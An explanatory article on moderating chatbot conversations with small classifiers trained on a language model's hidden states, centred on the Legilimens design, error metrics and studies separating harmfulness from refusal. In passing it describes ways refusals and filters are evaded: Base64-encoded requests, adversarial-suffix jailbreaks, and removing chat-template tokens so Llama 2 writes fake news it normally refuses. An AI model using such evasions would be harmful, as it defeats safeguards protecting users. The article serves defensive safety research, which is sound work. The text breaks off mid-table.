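# Content moderation from a language model's internal states at the first and last generated tokens

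## How language models generate text and what content moderation decides

Content moderation from internal states checks a chatbot's conversations using numbers the chatbot has already computed. A small classifier takes one vector from just before the model writes the first word of its answer and uses it to label the user's prompt as safe or unsafe. It takes another from when the model ends the answer and uses it to label the answer or the whole exchange. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed this design in *Legilimens* so that an operator would not have to run a second large model to moderate the conversations.

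### From prompt to end-of-sequence token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which replaces the vector at every position with a new one. The vector at a given position after a given layer is the *hidden state* for that position and layer. LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model often used in this literature, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a text of 100 tokens produces 3,200 hidden states. A method that reads a hidden state therefore has to specify both a layer and a position.

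Positions exchange information through attention, a mechanism inside each layer that mixes information from other positions into the current position's vector. In most chat models attention is *causal*, meaning that position *t* draws only on positions 1 to *t*. The states at the first word of a sentence therefore contain no information from the words that follow, while the states at the last word can draw on the whole sentence. Training determines which of the available information the model keeps at each position. A few models relax the causal rule for the prompt. ChatGLM3, one of the five models on which Wu and colleagues tested their method, lets prompt tokens attend to one another in both directions and applies the causal rule only to the tokens it generates. In either design, the last position of the prompt has access to the whole prompt.

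Before a user's message reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed format whose extra tokens mark who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, explains that a chat is still a plain sequence of tokens to the model and that formats differ even between closely related models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct encloses the user's message between two instruction markers, while Zephyr-7B puts a role label before each speaker's message. Many templates also append tokens that open the assistant's turn, because without them the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Other templates add no such tokens, but may still end with a marker that closes the user's message. The last token before the answer is therefore often part of the template and the same for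 every user.

The model first processes all *n* tokens of the formatted prompt in a single pass, called prefill. It uses the last layer's hidden state at position *n* to compute a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities and either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to these probabilities. The model appends this first response token at position *n* + 1, computes the hidden states there, and uses them to predict the next token. It repeats this step until it generates the end-of-sequence token, a vocabulary entry used only to mark the end, or the text reaches a length limit set by the operator.

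If the response has *m* tokens before the end marker, the model predicts that marker from position *n* + *m*. The *first-token state* is the hidden state at position *n*, computed from the whole prompt, and the *last-token state* is the hidden state at position *n* + *m*, computed from the prompt and the response. These names can be slightly misleading, because each state is one position before the token it helps to predict. The model computes both states during ordinary generation.

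### What a moderator decides

*Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 372 studies, defines content moderation as the systematic review and filtering of user-generated content to enforce a platform's policies. This definition comes from social media and fits chatbots imperfectly, because the operator's own model writes much of the text in a chat. What counts as "unsafe" also depends on the policy. The policy that Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) wrote for Meta in *Llama Guard* has six categories, including violence and hate, illegal weapons, and criminal planning. Under its self-harm rule, a reply to a user who expresses an intention to self-harm is unsafe unless it points to health resources, even if the reply is supportive. Another provider could reasonably decide otherwise, and a classifier trained on one policy will then make "errors" when judged by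 the other.

Wu and colleagues distinguish three moderation tasks. Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house without waking anyone, and the model declines to help. *Prompt moderation* (I-moderation, for input) determines whether the prompt is unsafe, and here it is. *Response moderation* (O-moderation, for output) determines whether the response is unsafe, and this refusal is safe. *Joint moderation* (IO-moderation) flags an exchange if either part is unsafe, so it flags this one. Inan and colleagues illustrate the reverse case with a user who innocently asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that recommends stealing one from a zoo. Joint moderation also flags this exchange, because the response is unsafe even though the prompt is safe.

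An operator who blocks on the prompt avoids the computation needed to generate an answer, but also cuts off conversations that the model would have handled well with a refusal or a careful reply. Response moderation leaves those conversations alone, but the model must generate the text first. Most chatbots also stream their answers word by word, so a verdict on the completed output may come after the user has read it, as Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) observe in *Toxicity Detection for Free*. Joint moderation is the strictest of the three tasks and reduces helpfulness the most.

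In response moderation, the moderator considers the prompt as well as the response. A list of quantities and temperatures is harmless in answer to a question about bread but may be dangerous in answer to one about explosives. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a moderation model, notes that a neutral-looking answer can become unsafe through the details it supplies in the context of the query. In its tests, several systems that did well on prompts did worse on responses, where a classifier has to determine whether the answer helps with the harmful aim.

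### Separate classifiers and the price of a second model

The usual way to moderate a chatbot is to send the text to a separate classifier. Older classifiers, such as Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's Moderation API, are toxicity models that grew out of online content moderation. Inan and colleagues object that these tools do not distinguish risks posed by the user from those posed by the assistant, that each tool enforces one fixed policy, that customers cannot retrain them, and that the underlying models are small.

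Llama Guard is a *guard model*, a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Its developers fine-tuned Llama2-7b on three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses labeled by an in-house team of testers. Llama Guard receives a text in four parts: the list of forbidden categories, an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant, the conversation itself, and the format of the verdict. It then generates "safe" or "unsafe", and follows "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories. Operators can get a graded score from the probability of that first token. Like the chatbot, the guard goes through prefill and generation, over a conversation that the chatbot has already processed.

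Guard models have changed a good deal since 2024, so outperforming Llama Guard 2 that year is weaker evidence today than it was then. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists Llama Guard 4 (2025) at 12 billion parameters and Qwen3Guard (2025) at 0.6 to 8 billion, with 1.19 million training samples for Qwen3Guard. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a streaming version of Qwen3Guard that classifies each token as the text is generated, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which reasons from a policy supplied by the operator. The Llama Guard line no longer leads. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) places WildGuard and Qwen3Guard among the strongest classifiers it tested and finds that Llama Guard 3 and 4 trail on held-out sets that mix safe and unsafe items.

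A small classifier takes little computation to run, but it understands less than the model it protects, and attackers can exploit the difference. Wu and colleagues give the example of Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into an unreadable string of characters. A capable chatbot can process a request in that form, and a simple filter lets it through. A large guard model narrows the gap in understanding but requires more computation. Hu and colleagues put the overhead of a separate detector at up to twice the original computation.

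Wu and colleagues make use of the large model that the operator already runs on every conversation. If the hidden states of this *host model* contain the information needed for moderation, the operator only has to train and run a small classifier on them. *PGuard* (2026), from a group at Alibaba, calls methods of this kind "native" guardrails and separate classifiers "external" ones. The native approach saves computation but requires access to the host's internals, which an operator with its own copy of the model has and a customer who rents the model through an interface generally lacks. In *PGuard*'s evaluations, earlier native methods also lagged behind the leading external guards in detection.

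### Measuring the errors

Published comparisons use several measures, and the same classifier can do very well on one and poorly on another. Hu and colleagues used ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users. Its test set has 4,721 benign prompts and 362 toxic ones. The counts below use those totals, but the numbers flagged and passed are invented for a hypothetical filter.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
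|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 300 | 62 | 362 |
| Safe prompts | 236 | 4,485 | 4,721 |

*Accuracy* is the share of correct decisions, (300 + 4,485) / 5,083 or 94.1%. The *false positive rate* is the share of safe items that the filter flags, 236 / 4,721 or 5.0%, and the *false negative rate* is the share of unsafe items that it misses, 62 / 362 or 17.1%. The high accuracy can be misleading, because a filter that never flags anything would score 92.9% on the same data while missing every toxic prompt.

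*F1* ignores the safe items that pass correctly. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right, here 300 / 536 or 56.0%) and recall (the share of unsafe items caught, here 82.9%), and comes to 66.8%. F1 depends heavily on the mix of safe and unsafe items in the test set. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, the same filter, with the same two error rates, would have an F1 of 88.2%. F1 scores from different benchmarks are therefore hardly comparable. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents a family of small guard models, reports lower F1 on responses than on prompts in all three benchmarks that label both. The gap is largest, 95.9 for prompts against 71.9 for responses, on a set where most responses are safe. Harmful responses may well be harder to detect, as the paper's analysis holds, but the mix of items could account for part of that gap.

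All these figures depend on a threshold. Most classifiers output a score, and the operator decides how high it must be to trigger a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe items but also flags more safe ones. *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots the share of unsafe items caught against the false positive rate, summarises all thresholds at once. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. However, it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use in a real service. Hu and colleagues consider even a 5% false positive rate unacceptable where most prompts are benign (in the invented example above, nearly half of all flags fall on innocent users). They prefer to measure how many unsafe prompts a detector catches when it may flag only one safe prompt in a thousand.

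### Probes before moderation

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on the hidden states of a model whose own weights stay fixed. Researchers used probes to detect false statements before using them to detect unsafe content. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, fed 6,084 true and false statements on six topics to two language models, recorded the activations of a single layer, and trained a small neural network to tell the true statements from the false. They tested each network on a topic absent from its training data. Average accuracy ranged from 71% to 83% depending on the model, whereas asking a model directly whether a statement was true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, did little better than guessing. In one model, accuracy was 71% using the twentieth of 32 layers but only 64% using the last.

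It is unclear how far such a probe had learned truth rather than some regularity of its training sentences. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann later found that the Azaria–Mitchell classifier, trained only on affirmative statements, fails on negated ones. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, presented in 2025, Orgad, Toker and colleagues found that position also matters, because information about truthfulness is concentrated in specific tokens of an answer.

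Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, used hidden states to detect hallucinations, meaning confident but false output, without training a classifier. They had a model answer each question ten times, took the middle-layer state at the last token of each answer, and measured how widely the ten vectors scattered. They reasoned that a model without a firm answer will produce answers that differ in meaning. Wu and colleagues cite this work and Azaria and Mitchell's as precedents, and say that using hidden states for moderation was still largely unexplored.

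## Which internal states are read and how they become a verdict

The design of Legilimens is mostly a choice of which hidden states its small classifier reads. "First token" and "last token" can each refer to more than one position.

### Splitting the moderator in two

A moderator is a function *M* that takes a text *X* and returns a label. To train one, a developer collects texts with correct labels *y* and adjusts the function's parameters to minimise the average of a loss *L*, which measures how far the output is from the correct label. Given enough data, more parameters usually mean better accuracy at a higher cost. Wu and colleagues avoid most of that cost by writing the moderator as two functions, one applied after the other:

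*M*(*X*) = *C*(*H*(*X*))

Here *H* is a portion of the host model, with parameters ψ, and *C* is the added classifier, with parameters φ. Training leaves ψ alone and chooses φ to minimise the average of

*L*(*C*(*H*(*X*)), *y*)

Together, ψ and φ form a moderator with billions of parameters. Nearly all of them are in ψ, which the operator already runs on every conversation. Wu and colleagues call this reuse "free-riding".

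The accuracy of such a moderator depends on more than size. The host's developers fitted ψ to predict text and hold conversations, not to match moderation labels. A small classifier can detect a distinction only if the hidden states already encode it in a form that a few more steps of computation can extract. Fine-tuning a guard model can change every layer to bring out the difference between safe and unsafe text, but training Legilimens leaves the host unchanged. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the host's states are good enough.

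Wu and colleagues refer to the host's layers as *blocks*, a useful word here because the classifier has layers of its own. A host with *K* blocks computes a hidden state *h*(*k*) after each block *k*. The classifier's input *z* joins the last *m* of these states, all from the same position, end to end:

*z* = [*h*(*K* − *m* + 1), …, *h*(*K*)]

LLaMA2-7B has 32 blocks, so with *m* = 3 the input consists of the outputs of blocks 30, 31 and 32. The default, *m* = 1, uses only the final block. Wu and colleagues use the last blocks because the text has by then passed through all of the host model's parameters. But the final block's output is used directly to predict the next token, so information that does not help with that prediction may be weaker there than in earlier blocks. In one model, for example, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier of true and false statements did better on the twentieth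 layer than on the last.

### Settling the positions

The equations in the Legilimens paper use *m* for both the number of blocks and the length of the response. From here on, *m* is only the number of blocks, and *T* is the number of response tokens before the end-of-sequence token. The first-token state is at position *n*, the end of the formatted prompt, and the last-token state is at position *n* + *T*. For a formatted prompt of 20 tokens and a response of 50, these are positions 20 and 70.

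| Position | What a causal model has processed there | What it predicts there | Use in Legilimens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First prompt token | Second prompt token | None |
| *n* | Whole prompt | First response token | Prompt moderation |
| *n* + 1 | Prompt and first response token | Second response token | None |
| *n* + *T* | Prompt and whole response | End-of-sequence token | Response and joint moderation |
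| *n* + *T* + 1 | Prompt, response and end-of-sequence token | Nothing, because generation has stopped | None |

Wu and colleagues write the first response token as a function of the prompt alone and take their features from that computation. This puts the "first token" reading at position *n*, the last token of the prompt, so the verdict on a prompt does not depend on which words the service samples. At position *n* + 1, the model has already processed its first response token, and the state would reflect whether the answer begins with "Sure" or "Sorry". If the service samples its tokens, the same prompt could then lead to different first words and different verdicts. The state at the first token of the prompt would be useless for moderation, because in a causal model it draws on that token alone, which is often a marker that opens every conversation.

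"The last token" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the last token of the prompt or of the response. The prompt's last token is at position *n*, so a study that probes it reads the first-token state. For the response, Legilimens reads position *n* + *T*, where the host has processed the final word or punctuation mark and predicts the end-of-sequence token. It does not read position *n* + *T* + 1, which would require feeding that token back into the host for another pass after generation has stopped.

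The scheme assumes that the host ends its own answer. If a length limit cuts the answer off after *T* tokens, the host has sampled the last token at position *n* + *T* − 1 but has not processed it. The operator must either run the host for one more step or read the state one position early. Either way, the classifier receives a state from an unfinished answer.

Reading a single position also keeps the classifier's input the same size, however long the conversation is. The last *m* blocks produce a set of vectors for every token, but Legilimens keeps only the set at one position. That set contains *m* × *d* numbers, where *d* is the length of the host's vectors.

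### From 4,096 numbers to a label

Suppose LLaMA2-7B handles the conversation with a 20-token prompt and a 50-token response, with the default *m* = 1. During prefill, the final block produces a table of 20 × 4,096 numbers, one row per prompt token. The software copies row 20 to the prompt classifier. After the host has generated and processed the 50 response tokens, the software copies the row for position 70 to the response classifier or the joint classifier.

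The default classifier is a simple neural network, a multi-layer perceptron with three layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights and adds learned offsets. Between the layers, a nonlinear function (commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero) lets the network compute more than a weighted sum of its inputs. The network outputs a score for "unsafe".

Wu and colleagues put the size of the classifier at 8,000 to 4.7 million parameters for one to three layers, but do not state how wide the layers are. The lower figure fits a single layer with two outputs, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe", because 4,096 × 2 weights and 2 offsets make 8,194 parameters. The upper figure would fit a network with intermediate layers of 1,024 and 512 numbers:

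| Layer | Numbers in → numbers out | Weights and offsets |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4,096 → 1,024 | 4,195,328 |
| Second | 1,024 → 512 | 524,800 |
| Third | 512 → 2 | 1,026 |
| Total | | 4,721,154 |

These widths are only inferred from the total, and other widths could give nearly the same number. With any of them, the classifier has less than a thousandth of the host's parameters. However, the total of 4.7 million can only apply to small values of *m*. With *m* = 9, the input has 36,864 numbers, and a first layer of the width assumed here would alone need 37.7 million weights.

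A classifier works only with the host model it was trained for. Falcon's vectors have 4,544 numbers, so a classifier built for LLaMA2 cannot accept them. Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA2, has vectors of the right length, but fine-tuning changes what the numbers mean. Wu and colleagues trained separate classifiers for each host. An operator who updates the chat model should at least test the classifier again, and will probably have to retrain it.

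### What each verdict can still stop

The prompt classifier uses the first-token state. The response classifier and the joint classifier both use the last-token state and differ only in their training labels. They can therefore receive the same vector and should sometimes classify it differently, such as when the host model refuses an unsafe request.

Wu and colleagues define the three tasks in a way that allows other arrangements. For example, prompt moderation may use the response as evidence, and the response can clarify an obscure prompt. Legilimens moderates prompts without this evidence so that it can reach a verdict early.

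The prompt verdict is available after prefill, so a service can block the request before the host generates any text. The response verdict comes when the answer is complete. A service that has held the answer back until then can still withhold it, but one that has streamed it can only delete text the user may already have read, and perhaps end the conversation. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues) monitors the output as it streams, so that a service can stop a harmful answer partway through.

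Joint moderation covers the prompt, but its classifier reads position *n* + *T*, so it flags an unsafe prompt only after the host has answered it. An operator who wants to stop such prompts early also needs the prompt classifier, and running both produces more false alarms. If each flagged 5% of safe exchanges, and never the same ones, together they would flag 10%.

### Training the classifier

Each classifier is trained on labeled texts. In prompt moderation, the text is the prompt, labeled for safety. In response moderation, the text is the prompt followed by the response, but the label covers only the safety of the response. Wu and colleagues include the prompt because the host model never processes a response by itself in deployment. Joint moderation uses the same combined text with a label for the whole exchange.

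The responses came from existing datasets, not from the host models. In a causal model, each state depends only on the tokens up to its position, so a model given a ready-made response after the prompt computes the same states as if it had generated those tokens itself, apart from rounding. In a prefix decoder (the two-way design of ChatGLM3), this holds only if the software treats the response as generated text and not as part of the prompt.

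The texts themselves may differ more, because a host writes answers in its own style and refuses some of the requests that a dataset's responses fulfil. Once deployed, the classifier will therefore receive answers unlike those in its training data. The host might also have continued past the point where the dataset's response ends. In that case, the state at the final position is only analogous to a last-token state, because the host would not have predicted the end-of-sequence token from it.

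For response moderation, Wu and colleagues trained on 88,657 of the 110,822 question-and-answer pairs in BeaverTails. All the questions in BeaverTails are unsafe, so the response classifier learned to separate safe from unsafe answers to unsafe questions.

For joint moderation, they combined BeaverTails items with an equal number from Alpaca-GPT4, a dataset for training models to follow instructions, and treated all the Alpaca-GPT4 items as safe. Every BeaverTails exchange has an unsafe prompt, so it counts as unsafe whatever the response. A classifier can therefore label the whole set correctly by recognising which dataset an exchange came from, without having to detect a harmful answer to an innocent question, such as the advice to steal a tiger from a zoo.

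Wu and colleagues trained the classifier on one NVIDIA RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. They kept the host frozen and adjusted the classifier with Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm, for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. They used batches of 256 examples, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight-decay penalty of 0.001, which discourages large weights. A frozen host gives the same vector for the same text every time, so an operator can run it over the data once and store the results. At two bytes per number, the vectors for all the BeaverTails training items would take up about 0.7 gigabytes. To prepare the classifier for attacks, Wu and colleagues also had LLaMA2 rewrite a fifth of the unsafe training prompts as jailbreak prompts.

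### How many blocks, and how deep a classifier

Wu and colleagues varied *m* from 1 to 9 to test whether more blocks would help. In joint moderation, the largest change was 0.372 percentage points, in Dolly, where accuracy rose from 98.043% to 98.415%. They conclude that the states are "inherently comprehensive" and that combining blocks improves performance only marginally. But accuracy on the joint task was already at least 98% in every host, on labels that follow the source of the data, so there was little room for improvement. Response moderation is harder, and its results are more informative. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

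| Blocks read (*m*) | ChatGLM3 | LLaMA2 | Falcon | Dolly | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.4 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 81.5 | 85.4 |
| 3 | 85.9 | 87.3 | 86.0 | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| 5 | 85.9 | 87.7 | 86.3 | 79.4 | 86.0 |
| 7 | 86.5 | 87.4 | 86.5 | 66.7 | 85.7 |
| 9 | 86.6 | 87.8 | 85.9 | 64.9 | 86.4 |

Using nine blocks instead of one raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points in ChatGLM3, 1.0 in Vicuna and 0.5 in LLaMA2. Falcon showed no consistent trend. In Dolly, accuracy fell from 81.5% to 64.9%, and Wu and colleagues do not discuss this exception.

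Dolly's decline is probably less severe than it looks, since its AUC fell only from 0.897 to 0.869. At *m* = 9, the listed error rates are 15.7% of safe responses flagged and 16.6% of unsafe responses missed. A classifier with those rates would be about 83% to 84% accurate on any mix of safe and unsafe responses, so the reported accuracy of 64.9% cannot describe the same classifier at the same threshold. A badly placed threshold would lower the accuracy and barely change the AUC, as happened here. Accuracy and error rates also disagree slightly at *m* = 1 in four of the five hosts, so the response accuracies are uncertain by a point or two, and a half-point gain from extra blocks means little.

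The classifier's depth made more difference. Three layers gave the best accuracy in six of the ten combinations of host and task, and in the other four a deeper network was better by less than 0.2 points. A single layer, which can only compute weighted sums of the 4,096 numbers, scored 1.9 to 5.7 points below three layers on responses but at most 0.7 points below on the joint task. A nonlinear classifier is evidently needed to extract some of the information about a response's safety, while a weighted sum is almost enough to tell BeaverTails from Alpaca-GPT4.

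Response accuracy was lower with nine layers than with three in all five hosts. Dolly's accuracy fell to 51.1% with an AUC of 0.46, which is no better than guessing. A misplaced threshold cannot explain an AUC that low, so that network probably failed to train. The error rates listed for it, 11.2% and 22.9%, would require an AUC of at least 0.68, so they must come from a different training run or a mistake in the tables.

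These experiments did not cover prompt moderation, so they do not directly support using one block and three layers on the first-token state. They also did not test a middle block by itself. The input always included the final block, and even with *m* = 9 it reached back only to block 24 of LLaMA2's 32. Extra blocks added little, but an earlier block could still provide a better signal.

Later designs read more of the host's internal states. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) describes a moderator that classifies a prompt by how far its states at several layers are from prototypes of safe and unsafe prompts. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to deviations in directions where the data vary widely. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) describes a classifier that learns the choice of tokens and layers from data. It combines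 the hidden states of all tokens at all layers in two stages, while the host stays frozen, as in Legilimens. This removes the need to choose a position in advance, but the classifier has to process an input that grows with the text.

### Small training sets and separate harm categories

Labeled examples are expensive, especially for an operator with its own policy, so Wu and colleagues trained joint classifiers on small subsets of the full 86,162 examples. The classifiers' accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

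| Training examples | ChatGLM3 | LLaMA2 | Falcon | Dolly | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94.8 | 97.3 | 93.8 | 86.5 | 91.3 |
| 500 | 97.0 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 91.5 | 94.7 |
| 1,000 | 95.2 | 96.4 | 96.3 | 93.9 | 95.7 |
| 5,000 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 97.8 |
| 10,000 | 98.3 | 99.4 | 98.6 | 96.8 | 98.3 |
| 86,162 | 98.9 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.0 | 99.0 |

With 100 training examples, accuracy ranged from 86.5% to 97.3%, but the kind of error varied widely between host models. With Falcon, the classifier flagged 17.2% of safe exchanges and missed 0.9% of unsafe ones. With ChatGLM3, it flagged only 1.4% of safe exchanges but missed 12.7% of unsafe ones. Between 500 and 1,000 examples, accuracy dropped for three of the five hosts while AUC rose slightly for all five, so the drop more likely came from the threshold than from how the classifier ranked the exchanges. An operator with so little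 data would benefit from setting the threshold on examples kept out of training.

The experiment tests only the joint task, where the two classes come from different datasets and are easy to tell apart. It does not show how many examples an operator would need for response moderation, where the classifier must distinguish safe from unsafe answers to similar questions.

An operator may also want to know what kind of harm a prompt involves, for instance to send threats to a human reviewer and filter obscenities automatically. Wu and colleagues tested this on Jigsaw, a set of comments with labels for several kinds of toxicity. They trained five separate yes-or-no classifiers on the host's states, so one text can receive several labels, and an operator can add a category by training another small network. With *m* = 1, the results were:

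| Category | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 80.5% | 6.7% | 22.9% | 0.936 |
| Identity attack | 93.2% | 1.7% | 12.3% | 0.988 |
| Insult | 90.6% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 0.969 |
| Threat | 85.6% | 2.2% | 15.8% | 0.975 |
| Sexually explicit | 82.8% | 1.0% | 29.7% | 0.965 |

The classifiers missed between 9% and 30% of the items in their categories. Wu and colleagues suspect that imbalanced training data is the cause. The original set has 7.72 other comments for every sexually explicit one, and they re-sampled the data to reduce the imbalance. The classifier for sexually explicit text ranks items well and flags only 1.0% of the other items, so a lower threshold would catch more sexually explicit text but add some false alarms.

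For threats and obscene comments, reading three blocks instead of one had an effect similar to raising the threshold. The share of missed threats rose from 15.8% to 27.6%, and the share of missed obscene comments from 22.9% to 37.8%, while false alarms fell in both categories. Ranking, as measured by AUC, improved slightly in both.

### Hosts with other architectures

Wu and colleagues define the two states by the token the host model is about to produce, which lets the method work with models that process the prompt differently. In a causal decoder, position *n* is the only prompt position that draws on the whole prompt. In a prefix decoder, every prompt position does, but the model still predicts the first response token from one state, which the classifier reads.

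An encoder-decoder model processes the prompt with one stack of blocks, the encoder, and writes the response with another, the decoder. The decoder begins with a start marker and receives information about the prompt through cross-attention, which links each of its positions to the encoder's output. The first-token state is the decoder's state at the start marker, and the last-token state is its state at the end of the response. Cross-attention gives both states access to the whole prompt, even though the prompt's tokens are not in the decoder's sequence.

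Wu and colleagues present the framework as suitable for almost all language models, but they tested it on only five host models, all decoder-only with 6 to 7 billion parameters. They classify ChatGLM3, which has 28 blocks, as a prefix decoder and the other four, which have 32 blocks each, as causal decoders. They tested no encoder-decoder models, such as Flan-T5. They also lacked the hardware for host models with 70 or 175 billion parameters, which they expected to give better results.

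The five hosts differ more in their training than in their size. Dolly, fine-tuned on only about 15,000 instruction examples, gave the lowest response accuracy at the default settings. Vicuna, a version of LLaMA2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples, came within two points of LLaMA2 itself. More training in conversation might make a model's states more useful for moderation, but the hosts also differ in their pretraining data and attention mechanisms, and five models are too few to separate these influences.

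## What the state behind the first generated token captures

Wu and colleagues expect the first-token state to summarise the prompt, because attention at that position covers the whole prompt. Their results show that the state carries information about unsafe content. With LLaMA2 as the host model, the prompt classifiers were 82.2% accurate on HateXplain, 90.5% on Measuring Hate Speech, 88.4% on Jigsaw and 94.7% on OIG-Safety.

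But the state may not capture every property of the prompt, even though the host has access to all of it. The host computes this state to begin its reply, and if it is a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests, the state may mainly reflect whether it will refuse. The host usually refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, but not always. HateXplain, Measuring Hate Speech and Jigsaw consist of online comments, not requests to a chatbot, so high accuracy on them does little to show whether a classifier detects harmfulness or the host's upcoming refusal.

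### Before and after the template tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the hidden states at two positions near the end of the prompt: the last token of the user's text and the last template token. Both positions have access to everything the user wrote, and the state at the last template token is the first-token state. (In a chat format that adds nothing after the user's text, the two positions coincide.)

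They began by removing the template tokens that follow the user's text. The three models they studied then refused fewer of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set:

| Model | Refused with template tokens | Refused without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

Without the template tokens, for example, Llama 2 wrote a fake news article about a political candidate, a request it refuses in the normal format. This suggests that part of the computation behind a refusal happens at these tokens. However, the shortened format also differs from the one in which the models learned to refuse, and that difference alone could explain some of the drop in refusals.

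To find out what each position encodes, Zhao and colleagues averaged the states of harmful prompts that the model refused and the states of harmless prompts that it accepted. They did this separately for each layer and position. They then gave any other state *h* a cluster score:

*s*(*h*) = cos(*h*, *μ*(refused harmful)) − cos(*h*, *μ*(accepted harmless))

Here *μ* is an average state, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A positive score means *h* is closer to the refused harmful prompts.

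When the model handles prompts correctly, it refuses the harmful ones and accepts the harmless ones, so these prompts cannot show whether its states group by harmfulness or by refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore scored the prompts that the model handled wrongly. At the last token of the user's text, harmful prompts that the model accepted were mostly closer to the refused harmful group, and harmless prompts that it refused were closer to the accepted harmless group, so states at this position group by harmfulness. At the last template token, the pattern reversed and the states grouped by refusal. The reversal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. Of the positions tested, which ran from two tokens before the end of the user's text to the end of the template, only the last token of the user's text showed clear grouping by harmfulness in all three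 models.

With the full template, the models refused nearly everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so the accepted harmful prompts had to come largely from Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 categories of risk. The models refuse less without the template, so accepted prompts were easier to find for the user's last token. Some of the difference between the positions could therefore come from different prompts. A second analysis avoids this problem by scoring the same prompts at both positions in Llama 2 and averaging the scores over all layers. Harmless prompts that Llama 2 refused had low harmfulness scores at the user's last token, and many harmful prompts that it accepted still had positive scores there.

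### Steering with an inverted question

Grouping shows only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues tested what the states do by changing them while the model was running. They computed a *harmfulness direction* by subtracting the average harmless state from the average harmful state at the user's last token. They computed a *refusal direction* by subtracting the average accepted state from the average refused state at the last template token. The two directions are quite different. Their average cosine similarity in Llama 2 is about 0.1.

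Adding either direction to the states of a harmless prompt can make a model refuse it. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals for up to 94% of harmless prompts and the refusal direction for up to 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction was much less effective. A refusal could mean either that the model has started to treat the prompt as harmful or that it has only become more likely to refuse.

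They therefore appended a question to each prompt: could it cause harm? The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Now a harmful prompt calls for an affirmative word and a harmless prompt for a negative one, the reverse of the usual link between harm and refusal. In Qwen2, steering had these effects:

| Prompt | Direction added to the states | Answer without steering | Answer with steering |
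|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Towards harmfulness | "No" | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Towards refusal | "No" | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | Away from refusal | "No" | Tends towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Away from harmfulness | "Certainly" | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Away from refusal | "Certainly" | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

The third row is the most informative. Moving away from the refusal direction tends to make the model call a harmless prompt harmful, as one would expect if the direction controls the choice between negative and affirmative words. If the direction represented harm, the prompt should seem even safer and the answer should stay "No". Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave similar results with differently worded questions.

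Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but the refusal direction to all tokens, because it had almost no effect when added to the user's text alone. They describe their results as proof that harmfulness and refusal can be separated, not as a full account of how models encode them. They tested only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, but found that the separation varies by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, at the same two positions, the directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in layers 20 to 28. The same pattern appeared in five model families. This matters for Legilimens, which by default reads only the final block. Middle layers may mix harmfulness and refusal more closely, while late layers separate them, making it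 easier for a classifier to learn one instead of the other.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness score into a detector called Latent Guard. In every layer, it computes the score from the state at the user's last token, not from the first-token state, and it flags the prompt if the average across layers is positive. Latent Guard has no trained weights and needs only the average states of 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It classifies the prompt before the host model starts its answer.

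The main test used only prompts on which the host had failed. Each cell below gives the accuracy of Llama Guard 3 (an 8-billion-parameter guard model), then that of Latent Guard, in per cent. Llama Guard 3's accuracy varies by column because each host failed on different prompts.

| Test prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with adversarial suffixes | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.2 / 91.0 | 97.8 / 100.0 |
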